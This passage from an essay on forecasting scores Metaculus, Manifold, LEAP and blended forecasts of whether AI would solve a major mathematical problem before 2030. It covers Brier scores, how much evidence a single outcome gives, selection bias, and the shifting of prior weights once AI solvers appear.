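| Base rate with AI's 38% share | 6% | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Blend with the sparse forecast | 13% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
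| Blend with both mistakes fixed | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| LEAP panel, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Metaculus, independent AI before 2030 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Metaculus, AI solves the next problem | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Always saying 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the proofs count, every estimate did worse than a 50% forecast would have, and the method's 13% was second worst. If they don't count, the order reverses, so readers need to know how a question like this resolved, and why, before comparing forecasters on it.

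The Riemann forecasts had no such problem with wording, but one of them failed badly. Its median of December 2059 was 33 years too late and, at a constant rate, implied only about a 2% chance of a proof in the year it arrived. On another Metaculus question, *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters gave a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out to be true if anyone settled it by 2100, which scores 0.006. Mathematicians had a lot of evidence about whether the hypothesis was true and hardly any about when someone would prove it.

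### How much one outcome proves

The outcome is only weak evidence that the reader should have trusted the crowd alone instead of using the 13% blend. The crowd's 27% was 4.5 times as high as the base rate's 6%, so the outcome favours the crowd's approach over the base rate by 4.5 to 1. Someone who had thought those two approaches equally good would now give the crowd's an 82% chance of being the better one. Against the blend, the ratio is only about 2 to 1, which is about as much evidence as one coin flip coming up heads gives that the coin has two heads.

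Events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight. The Riemann proof isn't a second independent test, because the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics produced both results within three months. The example is also subject to selection bias, because people rarely write up sparse 13% forecasts for events that then didn't happen, even though those events are usually the majority.

Even so, no choice of w could have produced more than 27%, or 38% after translation, because an average always lies between its two inputs. Suppose a fully informed person in November 2025 would have said 70%. The 27% would then be off by 1.8 in log-odds, which squares to 3.4. Having only twenty forecasters would account for about 0.1 of that at the assumed σ² of 2. The rest would be error the forecasters shared, and 200 more with the same beliefs about AI would probably have made it too.

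Correcting for bias would have helped a little. General panels had been too cautious on benchmarks that resemble solving hard mathematical problems. Raising the translated forecast by 0.5 in log-odds, from 38% to 50%, and blending it with the reader's 9% prior gives about 24%. The prior still held the result down because it was based on a quarter-century in which only people were looking for solutions. When a new kind of solver appears, the base rate loses most of its value, so τ² should be larger and w higher. With τ² = 4.5, twice the earlier value, the formula would have given w = 0.68 for the same 20 forecasters.

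The same reasoning applies to the remaining forecasts. In November 2025, the 21 people who expected a Riemann proof in 2059 had a median forecast of May 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics. Their median was September 2072 for P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve. Readers should leave those dates out until the forecasters update them, because they predate both proofs and the same group was just wrong by 33 years in the same field.
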